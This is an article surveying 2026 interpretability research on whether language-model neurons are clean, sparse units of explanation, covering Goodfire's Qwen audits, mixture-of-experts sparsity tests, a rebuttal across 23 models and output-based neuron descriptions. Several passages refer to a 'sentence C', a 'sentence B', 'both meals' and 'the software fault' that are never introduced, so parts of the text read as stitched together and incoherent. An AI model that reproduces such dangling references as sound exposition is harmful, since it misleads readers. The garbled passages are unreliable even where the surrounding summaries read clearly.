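
Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its priorities now include safety work and ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Other researchers argue that a model's own neurons are better units for explaining it than the field had assumed. Explanations based on neurons don't rely on a second network, whose behavior researchers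 could mistake for the model's.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of a model's behaviour can be as sparse with MLP neurons as with SAE features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim about neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Modern neurons can take negative as well as positive values, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

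Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that many apparent mixtures grow out of a single meaning. One neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

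A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, a language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

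However, random text is an easy comparison, and sentence C would be a much harder one. A passage that activates a neuron for "menu" will usually be about a different topic from a random passage, so a judge given the description "restaurant meals" could score well even if the neuron detected only the word "menu".

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the figures on sparsity. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the increase in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, the share was 12% rather than 7.8% once the count included an expert that processes every token. These results suggest that a complete account of how a large model processes sentence B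 could involve a very large number of neurons, though they don't contradict the claim that individual neurons have clear meanings.

### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead describes what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to put it into words. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" in two unrelated texts, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it seem to mix computer security with the Bible, but its output shows that it has the single, simple function of adding "John".

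Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This fits the suspicion that some SAE features seem to vanish between layers because the layers have separate dictionaries.

A single neuron can represent more than a list of typical words, at least for some broad categories. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

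The John neuron also shows that a neuron that responds to two very different texts may look abstract when it only promotes the same next word in both. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where word-promoting neurons are common, but the same confusion could arise in the middle layers. To count as a situation feature, a neuron should respond to both meals and not to the software fault, and its output should affect several different predictions that depend on the meal. Neurons have a clear advantage over averaged features in this test because each neuron writes directly to the residual stream that later layers read. However, the representation of the meal may still be spread over many neurons, each representing only part of it.
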